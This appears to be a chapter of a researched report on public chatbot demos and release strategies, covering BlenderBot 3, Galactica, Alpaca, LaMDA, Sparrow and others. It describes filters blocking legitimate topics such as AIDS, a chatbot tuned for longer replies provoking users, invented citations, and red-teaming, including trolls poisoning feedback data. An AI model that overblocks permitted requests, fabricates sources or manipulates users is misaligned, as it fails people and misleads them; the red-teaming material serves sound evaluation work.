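User flags are also a poor guide to which conversations contain inappropriate replies. Crowdworkers found such replies four times as often in adversarial conversations as in standard ones, but users flagged about 0.1% of messages in both. A user who spends ten minutes trying to make a chatbot insult a minority has little reason to report the insult, and one who believes that the 2020 election was stolen probably won't complain when the chatbot agrees.

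The crowdworkers can make mistakes too, and some of the messages they rated good may have offended the person who flagged them. But a lab that relied only on flags would have concluded that BlenderBot 3 was getting safer. The flag rate fell from 0.16% before the launch to about 0.1% over the following months, even though users had become more hostile.

### Why most users gave no feedback

Only 31% of users ever gave a thumbs up or down, and about 4% of the chatbot's messages received one. Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) studied how a demo's design affects this feedback in *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (HCI means human-computer interaction). They paid 40 Americans $100 each for a 90-minute session. Each participant talked to BlenderBot 3 for 10 to 20 minutes while thinking aloud, then filled in a questionnaire and was interviewed.

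Most participants said they were willing to help research by giving feedback, but some didn't want to interrupt a conversation to rate a message. One said, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it", and that any evaluating would have to wait until afterwards. Behrooz and colleagues conclude that the more engaging a conversation is, the less likely people are to stop and rate it. If they're right, a lab will get too little feedback about the conversations that went well. The researchers suggest asking for ratings when the topic changes or when the user seems less absorbed.

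Half the participants saw a version with a simple cartoon face. They rated the chatbot's emotional awareness at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.5 among those who saw no face, although most participants did not think the face had affected them. Those who saw the face also said they were more willing to give feedback, but the study was so small that this difference, like most of the others, could well be due to chance. Still, it seems that a lab can change how people respond to a chatbot without changing the model, so comparing ratings from demos with different designs is risky.

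The same forty participants, who chatted under observation, gave the chatbot almost the lowest possible score for offensiveness. They did not encounter the offensive replies that the public had found in a weekend.

### How Meta trained BlenderBot 3x

Meta used the demo's conversations to train an improved version called BlenderBot 3x. The company started with about 23,000 messages that crowdworkers had rated as good or bad.

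Meta then had to deal with unreliable feedback from the public. Its method comes from *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which calls the unreliable users trolls. One strange rating is weak evidence, but trolls tend to give many, so the method considers all of a user's ratings together. Suppose a user has rated ten messages. Software trained on a different part of the data predicts what each rating should be. A user who disagrees with two of the predictions may just have different tastes, but if the user disagrees with eight, Meta discards all ten ratings.

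Ju and colleagues tested several such filters on an artificial mix of data, half from helpful users and half from trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A safety classifier trained on all of it had an error rate of 31%. Removing individual suspicious labels reduced this to 19%. Also judging each user by their whole record reduced it to 12%, close to the 8% a perfect troll detector would have achieved.

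The filters failed against one kind of troll, who submits only subtly unsafe messages and marks them all safe. In this case, the filter that had done so well raised the error rate from 21% to 28%. Ju and colleagues suspect this happened partly because the data contained no correctly labeled examples of such messages. They consider this kind of troll realistic, so a determined group might still mislead a lab that used their method.

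Meta then trained a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people would call a message good or bad. Xu and colleagues trained it on different combinations of ratings and measured how often it agreed with crowdworkers. About 80,000 ratings from the public gave 80.7% agreement, and filtering out the trolls raised this to 82.0%. Fewer than 2,000 paid ratings did just as well, and the full set of paid ratings reached 88.8%. Adding the public's filtered ratings to the full paid set raised this only to 89.2%.

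This comparison favors the crowdworkers, since their opinions were the standard of accuracy. But the gap is so large that a lab with any money to spend should probably buy some ratings. The demo was still necessary because it supplied the messages the crowdworkers rated.

Once Meta had a reward model, it could label every message the chatbot had sent, including the vast majority that nobody had rated. Meta threw out examples labeled good if the user had written something unsafe, then fine-tuned the chatbot to produce replies like the remaining good ones.

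For the bad replies it used the Cringe loss, a method from *The CRINGE Loss* (2022). A loss is a number that measures how badly a model performs, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. Suppose a user says "I just got a puppy" and the chatbot answers "I hate dogs". At each word of this reply, the method picks another word to which the model also gave a high probability at that point. For "hate", it might pick "love". It then adjusts the model to make "love" more likely there and "hate" less likely.

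This method doesn't require anyone to write a better answer, because the model generates the alternatives. But it crudely penalizes every word of a bad reply, including harmless ones like "I", and nobody checks that the alternatives are better.

Finally, Meta had the improved chatbot write new replies, labeled them with the reward model, and trained on them too. Meta did three rounds of training in all.

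### Did the training work?

Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The percentage rose with each round of training, to 88.7% after the first and 90.9% after the second. The share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%.

These ratings cover 213 conversations from the demo that Meta had chosen because the earlier messages were safe, so they show that BlenderBot 3x was better at talking with ordinary users, but not how it responded to hostile ones. Meta also tested it in 957 conversations on the public website. Users gave a thumbs up to 3.47% of its messages, compared with 2.12% for the old version, and gave it slightly fewer thumbs down. However, they complained slightly more often that it made no sense or repeated itself.

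Xu and colleagues also tried adding all the conversations to the training data of a much smaller version of the chatbot. The reward model had classified 83.3% of that version's replies as good. Training it on all the users' messages lowered the score to 79.0%, and training it on all the chatbot's replies raised it only to 84.2%. Hancock and colleagues had taught their chatbot to imitate the people it talked to, but those people were paid crowdworkers, and the software kept only replies from people who seemed satisfied. Other crowdworkers rated a third of what BlenderBot 3's users wrote as bad.

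When the reward model sorted the chatbot's messages into good and bad first, the score rose to 90.4%, and then to 94.5% after a second round. These scores are probably too high, because the reward model was grading a chatbot it had helped to train. Applying the Cringe loss to other public datasets, without the demo's conversations, didn't help, which is decent evidence that the demo's data mattered and not just the method. Meta didn't test whether putting the same effort into new conversations with crowdworkers would have worked as well.

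Training on general feedback did little to improve safety. In the most adversarial conversations, the small chatbot gave safe replies 64.2% of the time before this training and 59.8% afterwards. Xu and colleagues then taught it to say that a subject was sensitive and ask to talk about something else. When it had one stock sentence for this, it was safe over 99% of the time, but it used the sentence so often that only 39.7% of its replies counted as good. They then varied the wording, had the chatbot name the topic, and added examples of when not to change the subject. The chatbot stayed just as safe, and its share of good replies returned to 90.4%.

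Meta also retrained the safety classifier on annotated messages from the demo. On demo data, its F1 score for finding unsafe messages rose from 51.4 to 98.4. But the test was unfair to the old classifier, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because it had already screened the chatbot's replies during the demo. Any unsafe reply left in the data was one it had missed.

The scores on three of four older test sets hardly changed. On the fourth, made up of messages that crowdworkers had written to fool a classifier, the score fell from 86.2 to 78.7. The new classifier had learned a lot about BlenderBot 3's users, but it was no better at catching unsafe messages in general.

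Filters also limit what a lab can learn from a demo. In a news article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe". For example, he said, it changed the subject when users asked about religion, much as Microsoft's Zo had done. Meta presumably learned little about how well the model could have discussed religion.

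### Learning from how people reply

Because so few people rate messages, a lab might try to infer what users liked from their behavior. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried this with 3.1 million of BlenderBot's messages and users' replies. They trained a classifier to predict, for example, whether a message would get a reply of at least 20 words. The chatbot then wrote 20 possible messages for each turn, and the classifier chose the one most likely to get a long reply.

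Crowdworkers compared the new messages with the original chatbot's. When the classifier was used to encourage long replies from users, the new messages won 12 percentage points more of the comparisons than they lost. The lead was 9.5 points when it was used to encourage joyful replies. Using it to encourage any reply at all, to keep users from leaving, didn't improve the chatbot.

It did make the chatbot more provocative. The share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking users into answering one more time. A language model labeled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time. Aiming for long replies also made the chatbot less friendly, which a lab that looked only at crowdworkers' preferences would have missed, because they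 liked those results best overall.

Aiming for joyful replies from users had the opposite effect, cutting controversial messages to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6%. However, Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy may also lead a chatbot to avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day. Someone who has just described losing a job is unlikely to reply with joy, however good the chatbot's answer.

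## Why did Meta's Galactica demo last only three days?

Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, on November 15, 2022. It closed the demo on November 17, after scientists showed that the model wrote convincing articles full of false statements. Meta had tested Galactica mainly on questions with short answers, but the website invited people to ask for whole papers. The models stayed available for download, so closing the demo mostly stopped casual users.

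### What Galactica was for

The Meta team that ran Papers with Code, a website matching research papers with their software, built Galactica to help scientists keep up with their reading. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) reports that one preprint server received an average of 516 papers a day in May 2022. A search engine can find a paper, but the reader still has to work out how it fits with the others. The team hoped a language model could do some of that work.

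Meta trained five versions of Galactica, the largest with 120 billion parameters. The training text included 48 million papers, along with textbooks, encyclopedias, computer code, chemical formulas and protein sequences. This collection was smaller and more carefully chosen than the huge amounts of web text that other labs mostly used, and Meta went through it about four times during training.

The team also put special markers around every citation in the training text. When the model reached such a marker, it predicted the title and author of a paper that would fit there, without looking anything up. This worked surprisingly well, but the model could produce a plausible fake title as easily as a real one.

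At launch, Meta advertised that Galactica could summarize research, solve math problems and "generate Wiki articles", according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). Meta's Yann LeCun tweeted that Galactica would write a paper with references and formulas. The demo was a website where anyone could type a subject into a text box.

### What people got from it

In *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality*, JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues (2022) describe asking Galactica for an article about the Signpost, the Wikipedia community newspaper they write for. They couldn't distinguish the prose from a person's, but the article wrongly stated that the Signpost had started out in print. Another user obtained several papers from Galactica on the benefits of eating crushed glass, including one that reviewed studies in which glass helped pigs gain weight.

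The blog AI Weirdness asked for a citation for the first proven demonstration of room-temperature fusion. Galactica offered a history of the laser, dated 1939. The book doesn't exist, lasers hadn't been invented by then, and nobody has demonstrated room-temperature fusion.

JPxG and colleagues explain such answers with a made-up prompt, "The reason Richard Nixon decided to invade Canada is because". A language model will complete the sentence with a reason because it has no separate step for checking whether the beginning is true. A model trained on scientific papers may be especially prone to this error, since scientists rarely write papers that describe their subject as imaginary.

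Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked Galactica about subjects he knew well, unlike people who asked about crushed glass to get nonsense. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," he wrote in a thread quoted by Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. Some of the citations credited real researchers with papers that didn't exist. This is worse than inventing the researchers too, because a reader who recognizes the name is more likely to trust the reference.

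Galactica's demo also blocked some reasonable requests. The computer scientist Willie Agnew found that "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing. The site had a content filter, and people whose requests were blocked saw a message reminding them that this was a scientific language model. AIDS is a major subject of medical research, so the filter was blocking legitimate requests, much as the one on Microsoft's Zo had.

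### What the tests could have revealed

Galactica did well on most of the tests in its paper. When asked for 434 equations by name, it got 68.2% right, compared with 49.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3. It scored 20.4% on a set of hard math problems, while a Google model more than four times its size scored 8.8%. It also set a record of 77.6% on a test of medical research questions, though its training had included practice questions from the same source.

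These were good results for the time, but each test answer was an equation, a number or a choice among options. An article contains many statements, and one false statement can spoil it. If the model gets each equation right 68.2% of the time and its errors are independent, a set of lecture notes with five equations will have all five right only about 15% of the time (0.682⁵). Nobody checked whole articles in the paper's tests, so the results couldn't show how often the articles were sound.

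Galactica's citation tests could have revealed the problem of invented citations. In the hardest test, the model had to name the work cited in a passage from a real paper. It was right for 36.6% of 1,869 passages, compared with 8.2% for the best search tool tested. That was impressive as a research result, but a user would still have got the wrong reference nearly two times in three.

A wrong title could be invented or could belong to a real paper that the authors hadn't cited, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Taylor and colleagues had already built an index of real references for the search tools, so they could have checked how many of the wrong titles appeared in it. That would have given Meta an estimate of how often the demo would make up a source.

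Even that estimate might have been too low. In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor, who led the project, told Lambert that the team had raised the demo's temperature to 0.7. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable word, and a higher value made Galactica's prose better but its citations worse. The public therefore seems to have used a version worse at citing than the one in the paper.

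One test did give a clear warning. On 817 questions about subjects such as health, law and finance, Galactica chose the truthful answer 26% of the time. This was better than the 21% scored by OPT, the Meta model on which BlenderBot 3 was based, but Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that it was still low. They also wrote that language models would need a way to verify their output before anyone used them in production, and left this for future work.

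The toxicity test was less informative. The model continued each of 5,000 prompts 25 times, and software scored the results for offensive language. Galactica did much better than other models, but each continuation was only 20 tokens, or roughly 15 words. According to JPxG and colleagues, one user got articles on the "benefits of antisemitism". An article like that could easily begin with 15 inoffensive words, and if it kept an academic tone, the software might not have flagged the rest either.

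The paper doesn't evaluate the content filter, whose worst mistakes someone could have found in an afternoon by typing in the names of university courses. The paper also doesn't describe any trial in which scientists used the model for their own work. Such a trial could have shown whether they noticed the model's errors, which matters a great deal because those errors look like ordinary scientific writing.

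### Why the warnings didn't help

The website warned users in capital letters never to follow a language model's advice "WITHOUT VERIFICATION", according to The News' *Critics reject Meta-trained AI made to make scientific research easier*. The site also listed limitations, including that the model could hallucinate, or make things up, and sound confident when it was wrong. JPxG and colleagues complain that the caveats came at the bottom of a long explanation of how good the site was.

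The advice to check Galactica's output was correct but hard to follow. Galactica was supposed to save scientists time, but someone who checks every sentence and reference in a generated literature review may not save any. The warning also reached only the person using the demo. Black, who predicted "an era of deep scientific fakes", worried that others might later read the text in a journal submission with no warning attached.

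Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025), in *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, blame the demo's quick end on the gap between Meta's promotion and what the model produced. The website described Galactica as a way to "manipulate what we know about the universe", and people judged it by that standard. The researchers contrast Galactica with BlenderBot 3, which Meta had launched three months earlier with fuller documentation and more modest claims, and kept open despite a scandal over that bot too.

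This explanation is plausible, but the two demos differed in other ways. A false sentence about medicine is more likely to mislead people for long than a chatbot's claim to be a plumber. Meta had also built BlenderBot 3's website to collect ratings and conversations, so it had more to lose by closing that demo.

### How Meta explained the closure

Meta announced that it had "paused" the demo and thanked people for their feedback. LeCun tweeted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" His complaint about misuse is fair when applied to the people who asked about crushed glass, but Black had used Galactica roughly as Meta suggested.

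A Columbia University statistics blog replied with a post called *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022). The post quoted MIT Technology Review, which accused Meta of "hubris" and of ignoring research on the flaws of language models.

The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) offered a better defense of Galactica than LeCun's. It observed that similarly powerful models were already free to download and hadn't produced the flood of fake news people had feared. It also argued that researchers might later use general-purpose models that were even less accurate than Galactica. Two weeks after Galactica closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up. Still, the presence of the same fault in other models is a weak reason to advertise one as a writer of scientific papers.

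A year later, Meta's Joelle Pineau told VentureBeat that the company had closed the demo "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She said that Galactica was "absolutely a research project", but that people had expected a product that would write their papers for them. She admitted that Meta had "probably misjudged" those expectations, and it hadn't published a guide to responsible use.

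Pineau also called the launch "low-key", which is hard to believe. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues report that the Twitter announcement got more than 7,000 likes and that senior Meta researchers, including LeCun and Pineau herself, shared it widely. If the public mistook a research project for a product, Meta encouraged the mistake with this publicity.

Taylor was franker in an account that the programmer Willison (2023) reposted. The team had eight people, far fewer than its rivals, and he wrote that they were overstretched and released a "demo of a base model without checks". A base model has learned to continue text but hasn't had the further training that teaches it to follow instructions or turn down bad requests. The team had assumed that people would accept the model "warts and all" because the site carried four disclaimers.

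Taylor also said the team had hoped to learn which questions scientists would ask a language model and use those questions in later training. Journalists instead tried the model on subjects it wasn't meant for, and he called the demo a "free goal" for them. "But yes we should have known better," he added.

If the aim was to collect scientists' questions, an open website was a poor way to do it. Taylor told Lambert that Meta already had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, to build a writing assistant. A trial among Overleaf's users would presumably have reached people who were writing papers, and far fewer who would enter joke prompts. But the team was in a hurry. Taylor thought OpenAI had perhaps 200 people working on language models, and he saw a premature demo as a way to catch up. "We probably took a lot more risk than we should have done," he said.

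He still thinks the criticism was overblown, and Lambert agrees. Taylor doubts that people would have received a better model more kindly, because they still distrusted Meta over the 2016 election. He also hinted that the demo came down for reasons that would astonish people and that he might not be free to discuss, so the public explanations may be incomplete. The bad publicity clearly came before the withdrawal, but it's uncertain how much it influenced Meta's decision.

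### What did closing the demo prevent?

Meta deliberately kept the models available after the demo closed, and its statement offered them to researchers who wanted to study the work or reproduce its results. Two days after the closure, somebody in the Lean community (2022), a group of mathematicians and programmers, noted in its chat that the models were still on GitHub. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues found that people were still downloading them thousands of times several months later.

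The largest version needed a server with specialized chips, though the smallest could run on an ordinary computer. Running any version took some technical skill. Closing the website therefore fits Pineau's explanation, because it kept Galactica away from students, journalists and curious scientists, who were most likely to be misled by it.

Closing the demo did much less to address Black's fear of fake papers. Anyone who wanted to produce them in bulk could download a model, and would probably have preferred to, since the downloaded version lacked the website's filter and warnings. Meta also stopped receiving the questions it had opened the demo to collect.

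Meta was more careful with its next language model, Llama, in February 2023. Researchers had to fill out a form to get it. When somebody asked why, LeCun said that after Galactica "people threw vitriol at our face". Within about a week, someone had leaked Llama on 4chan.

### Ask Delphi and Alpaca

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, opened a public demo called Ask Delphi in October 2021. Users described a situation in ordinary words and received a moral judgment of it. The system's paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), discusses its strengths and weaknesses. The institute kept the demo open with warnings and later switched it to a revised model called Delphi+.

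*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique based on an audit of Delphi, objects both to Delphi's individual mistakes and to how its makers presented it. They called it a model of descriptive ethics, which reports what people tend to think. The critique argues that Delphi is really "an inconsistent model of normative ethics", which tells people what is right, and does so unreliably. Retraining can correct particular answers but can't settle the second objection, because somebody who asks whether an action is wrong will probably take the reply as a verdict, though a warning may help a little.

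Ask Delphi's demo invited the same sort of question that its makers had studied and answered with a short judgment, so their tests were a better guide to what the public would see than Galactica's were. Users could also evaluate the answers more easily, because most people have an opinion about whether an action is wrong, but few can tell at a glance that a reference is fake.

Stanford University's Alpaca was closer to Galactica. Its makers fine-tuned the smallest version of Llama, with 7 billion parameters, on 52,000 examples of following instructions. In their announcement, quoted by Willison (2023) on March 13, they said it behaved much like one of OpenAI's models but cost less than $600 to reproduce. They put a public demo online and took it down on March 21, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

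Stanford cited only "the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters" in the statement quoted in TechSpot's *Stanford pulls Alpaca chatbot citing "hallucinations," costs, and safety concerns*, although several headlines blamed hallucinations. Stanford also said that the demo was meant to make the research accessible and had mostly done so. This is more convincing than it may sound, because a week of publicity is enough to show people that a cheap chatbot can work, even if it's a short time to learn what scientists want from one.

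Even a chatbot that cost $600 to build can be expensive to run as a public demo. A lab pays for a training run once, but it pays for computing every time somebody sends a message, so a popular free demo can soon cost more than the model did.

| | Galactica | Ask Delphi | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim made | Summarizes research and writes articles | Judges everyday moral situations | Behaves much like an OpenAI model, for under $600 |
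| Tests done | Equations, exam questions, citations, short toxicity samples | Moral questions with short answers | Comparison with the OpenAI model |
| Failure found | False articles, invented citations, blocked research topics | Inconsistent judgments | False answers, inadequate filters |
| Response | Closed after two days | Warnings and a revised model | Closed after about a week |
| What stayed available | The models | The demo | Training examples and code |

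Alpaca's closure, like Galactica's, did little to stop a determined user. AI Business' *That Was Fast* reported that the training examples and fine-tuning code were still available to download. Llama had already leaked, so a programmer with a few hundred dollars could build a copy of Alpaca without the content filters that Stanford had found inadequate.

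## What did labs that held back their chatbots do in place of an open demo?

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Anthropic built language models that they chose not to open to everyone straight away. Instead they released smaller versions first, vetted applicants, paid crowdworkers to attack the models, or let the public try a few narrow tasks. They avoided a launch like Tay's, but outsiders couldn't check most of what the labs reported, and the labs learned little about how ordinary users would behave.

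### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a general language model, in February 2019, and people soon built chatbots with it. OpenAI had trained four versions, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or fill social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released them over nine months, smallest first, so that it could use what it learned from each release to decide about the next.

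OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with the smallest of four versions in February. In May it released the second, along with samples of text from all four, which researchers could use to build detectors of machine-written text and to look for bias. The third followed in August with a first report on risks, and the largest in November.

Four universities also studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. Cornell studied whether people fall for machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could detect text from fine-tuned versions. OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse but no one carrying it out, and the discussion had declined by mid-May.

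That was reassuring about amateurs, but governments and criminal groups don't usually plan in public, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge. A spammer who found the small version too clumsy might also have been waiting for the large one, so seeing little misuse of the small version in the spring was only weak evidence of how people would use the large one in the autumn.

The delay also worked only if nobody else built the same model. A student in Munich reproduced GPT-2 and decided not to publish it, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Image generators later had the same problem. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and somebody leaked the model 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

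*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends independent audits during a staged release, with a neutral board choosing who gets early access. Otherwise, auditors may worry that the company will end their access if they publish something unflattering.

OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020 but kept the model on its own computers. People applied and explained what they wanted to build, and those OpenAI accepted could send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI said that selling access would help pay for its research, that few others could afford to run such a large model, and that it could respond to misuse more easily this way. It couldn't predict every use, so it began with a private trial and planned to widen access as it learned. It dropped the waiting list for access in November 2021.

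This arrangement let OpenAI cut off a user, or change the model for everyone, after discovering a problem. OpenAI had given up that ability with GPT-2, and Meta would lack it with Galactica.

### Meena and LaMDA

Google announced Meena, a chatbot trained on social media conversations, in January 2020. For *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers hold about 100 conversations with it and judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. They needed the second question because a program that said only "I don't know" and "ok" made sense 70% of the time. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for people and 56% for Cleverbot.

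These tests measured conversational skill. Google never encouraged the crowdworkers to provoke Meena, and a filter removed potentially toxic replies during the conversations. The results therefore did not show what a hostile user could make the model say.

In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) cited the challenges of safety and bias and wrote that Google was "not currently releasing an external research demo". They said Google might make the model itself available in the coming months to help other researchers.

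LaMDA, the successor to Google's Meena chatbot, was about 50 times larger. When Google announced LaMDA in May 2021, the company warned that language models can absorb biases, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information, and said that minimizing such risks was its highest priority.

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google tested its chatbot for unsafe replies. Crowdworkers held about 8,000 conversations with the model, each 5 to 10 turns long. They chatted naturally in some, raised sensitive subjects in others, and in the rest tried to make LaMDA violate a list of safety objectives. Three other crowdworkers then checked each reply against every objective. A reply counted as safe only if, for every objective, at least two of the three found no violation.

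Google used these judgments to train LaMDA to predict the safety of its own replies. The model wrote several possible replies, discarded any with a low predicted safety score and sent the best of the rest. Google tested it on 1,458 turns from the hostile conversations, which it had held out of the training data. The training made LaMDA much safer, whereas making the model larger had hardly helped. LaMDA still did considerably worse than crowdworkers who wrote replies themselves.

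But the test's hostile messages came from the same exercise as the training data, so a good score mainly showed that LaMDA could handle the kinds of attack these crowdworkers thought of. The messages were also fixed in advance, while a real attacker can read the reply and try again.

Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Most testers found common problems but not rare ones, which can be the most serious. People aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the crowdworkers, and Google wrote the safety objectives with American society in mind.

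### Dogs and only dogs

Google next tested LaMDA with its own staff. Pichai (2022), the company's chief executive, told its developer conference in May that thousands of employees had used the model and that this had reduced inaccurate and offensive replies, but he gave no figures for the reduction. He also announced AI Test Kitchen, an app that would let people outside the company try LaMDA.

Quartz reported that Google planned to start by inviting selected academics, researchers and policymakers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022), Google began releasing the app on August 25 to small groups of Americans who had asked for access.

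The app offered three tasks. In "Imagine It", the user named a place and LaMDA described it. In "List It", the user named a goal and LaMDA broke it into smaller steps. The third allowed an open-ended conversation "about dogs and only dogs" (Google, 2022). If the user brought up cricket, LaMDA was supposed to steer the conversation back to dogs. Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue.

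Before this, Google had asked in-house product experts to red-team the model. They found that it sometimes produced stereotypes about gender or culture, and sometimes didn't answer messages containing certain terms because it failed to distinguish harmless uses from hostile ones. Microsoft's Zo had a similar fault. Google added filters for users' messages and LaMDA's replies, and said the filters had reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

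AI Test Kitchen was a sensible way to test whether LaMDA could stay on a subject, which matters for many products. But Google had already decided what people could ask for, so it could learn little about what they wanted from a chatbot. People who joined a waiting list to talk about dogs were also probably more patient than those who targeted Tay.

### Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant

In September 2022, DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, described its chatbot Sparrow as a research model and proof of concept. DeepMind wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, including one against making threats and one against pretending to be human. It then asked paid participants to trick the chatbot into breaking a particular rule, and they succeeded 8% of the time. This is more thorough than just telling people to be difficult, because every rule gets tested, but it can miss harms that no rule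 covers.

DeepMind didn't open Sparrow to the public. Sparrow's 8% failure rate was good for the time, and about a third that of the model DeepMind had started from. But in a public demo, a few dozen determined users could have found enough failures for a news story in an afternoon.

Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, trained the first version of its assistant, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company said in March 2023 that it was careful about showing its most advanced work because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began offering Claude to users once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

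Anthropic was worried about what other developers would do after seeing a good chatbot, and better filters wouldn't have solved that. But the company published nearly 39,000 attacks that crowdworkers had made on its models, which let other researchers study how people attack a chatbot even though they couldn't try the assistant.

### Advice on when to release

The most detailed advice of the period came from Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*. Three of the seven researchers worked at Facebook, which later became Meta. They describe three ways in which a chatbot can do harm:

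- The instigator effect, or Tay effect, occurs when the chatbot produces harmful content itself.
- The yea-sayer effect, or ELIZA effect, occurs when it agrees with something harmful that the user said, or otherwise responds badly to it.
- The impostor effect occurs when it gives unsafe advice in a dangerous situation. In one experiment, a person taking the painkiller OxyContin asked Apple's Siri how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the person concluded that it was safe to drink until then.

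They provide automatic checks, called unit tests, for the instigator effect. The chatbot answers 180 messages in each of four settings: friendly chat, ordinary tweets, offensive remarks and deliberate provocation. The tests then check its replies using a list of offensive words, a safety classifier and a commercial toxicity detector.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) collected the provocative messages for *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* by paying crowdworkers to goad chatbots into saying something offensive. Across 5,784 conversations, roughly a quarter of the chatbots' replies were offensive.

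Facebook used the unit tests on BlenderBot 2, which it released for download in 2021. ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0* reports that at least one tool flagged 2.22% of BlenderBot 2's replies to tweets (4 of 180), compared with 15.00% (27 of 180) for the first BlenderBot. BlenderBot 2 also did better on the provocative messages, but this is less impressive because Facebook had trained it on conversations from the same collection.

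The improvement was probably real, but the percentages poorly predict what the public would see. When Dinan and colleagues checked the tools on 500 messages that people had already labeled, the safety classifier caught the most unsafe messages, but still only 49% of them. It also wrongly flagged some messages, such as a chatbot saying it was "more of a whiskey guy".

The yea-sayer effect was harder to test because small changes in wording could reverse a chatbot's answer. The first BlenderBot replied "I know, right?" to the claim that women are usually foolish, but disagreed when the user said "I think women are foolish". For the impostor effect, the researchers knew of no open-source tool for detecting dangerous situations in conversations with chatbots, so they could only urge others to build one.

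They also offer "integration tests", in which crowdworkers judge whether a reply would be acceptable in a friendly conversation with a stranger. They warn that these crowdworkers may differ substantially from a chatbot's eventual audience.

Test results are only one part of their advice. They list eight matters to settle before a release and work through them for an imaginary research demo on a website:

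| Matter | Question to answer | Advice for a small demo |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | What is the release for? | Decide whether the aim is to collect data or to inform the public |
| Audience | Who will use it? | Control the number of users and expect non-experts |
| Envisioned impact | What good or harm could it do? | Review what happened with similar systems |
| Impact investigation | How often does it misbehave? | Run tests, then try it on a smaller group like the intended audience |
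| Wider viewpoints | Who outside the team should comment? | Ask the people in that trial |
| Policies | What limits will apply? | Use passwords, a minimum age and a cap on users |
| Transparency | What will users know? | Say briefly who runs it, what could go wrong and that it is a machine |
| Feedback | How will complaints lead to changes? | Make problems easy to report and consider an updated version |

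Meta followed much of this advice a year later with BlenderBot 3, though it didn't keep the audience small. A large gap in the advice is that it sets no threshold for when bad results should stop a release. Dinan and colleagues didn't intend it to block useful research except in extreme cases. A lab could answer all eight questions honestly, find that its chatbot insults one user in 50, and still open the demo.

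### The price of waiting

Holding a chatbot back makes most sense when its makers can't yet measure the harm it might do. In early 2020 Google had published no test of how Meena responded to hostile users, so users of an open demo would have been the first to find out. The delay gave Google time to develop better tests. By the time outsiders could try LaMDA, the company had run thousands of adversarial conversations and brought in expert red-teamers.

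But nobody outside Google could check the results. Adiwardana and colleagues could compare Meena with Mitsuku, Cleverbot and XiaoIce because those chatbots were available to outsiders. XiaoIce scored only 31%, and its developers replied that the testers had shared an account and used a limited version, both of which would have hurt its performance. They couldn't test Meena themselves. Google published some of Meena's conversations, but readers couldn't ask their own questions, and the replies had already passed through the filter. A year and a half later, Dinan and colleagues noted that Google's experiments were difficult to reproduce because it hadn't released the model to other researchers.

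The labs also missed out on the kind of organic data that Meta got from BlenderBot 3. Labs can pay crowdworkers to be hostile, but that doesn't show how many real users will be. Google tested LaMDA internally for about a year before opening AI Test Kitchen, where the public could use the model to imagine places, make lists and talk about dogs. Three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which anyone could use to talk about almost any topic.

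## How did ChatGPT, Bing and Bard change the research preview?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free research preview on November 30, 2022, and began selling subscriptions to it the following February. Microsoft soon released its Bing chatbot as a preview, and Google released Bard as an experiment. These labels still meant that users should expect faults, but no longer that the company was undecided about selling the product.

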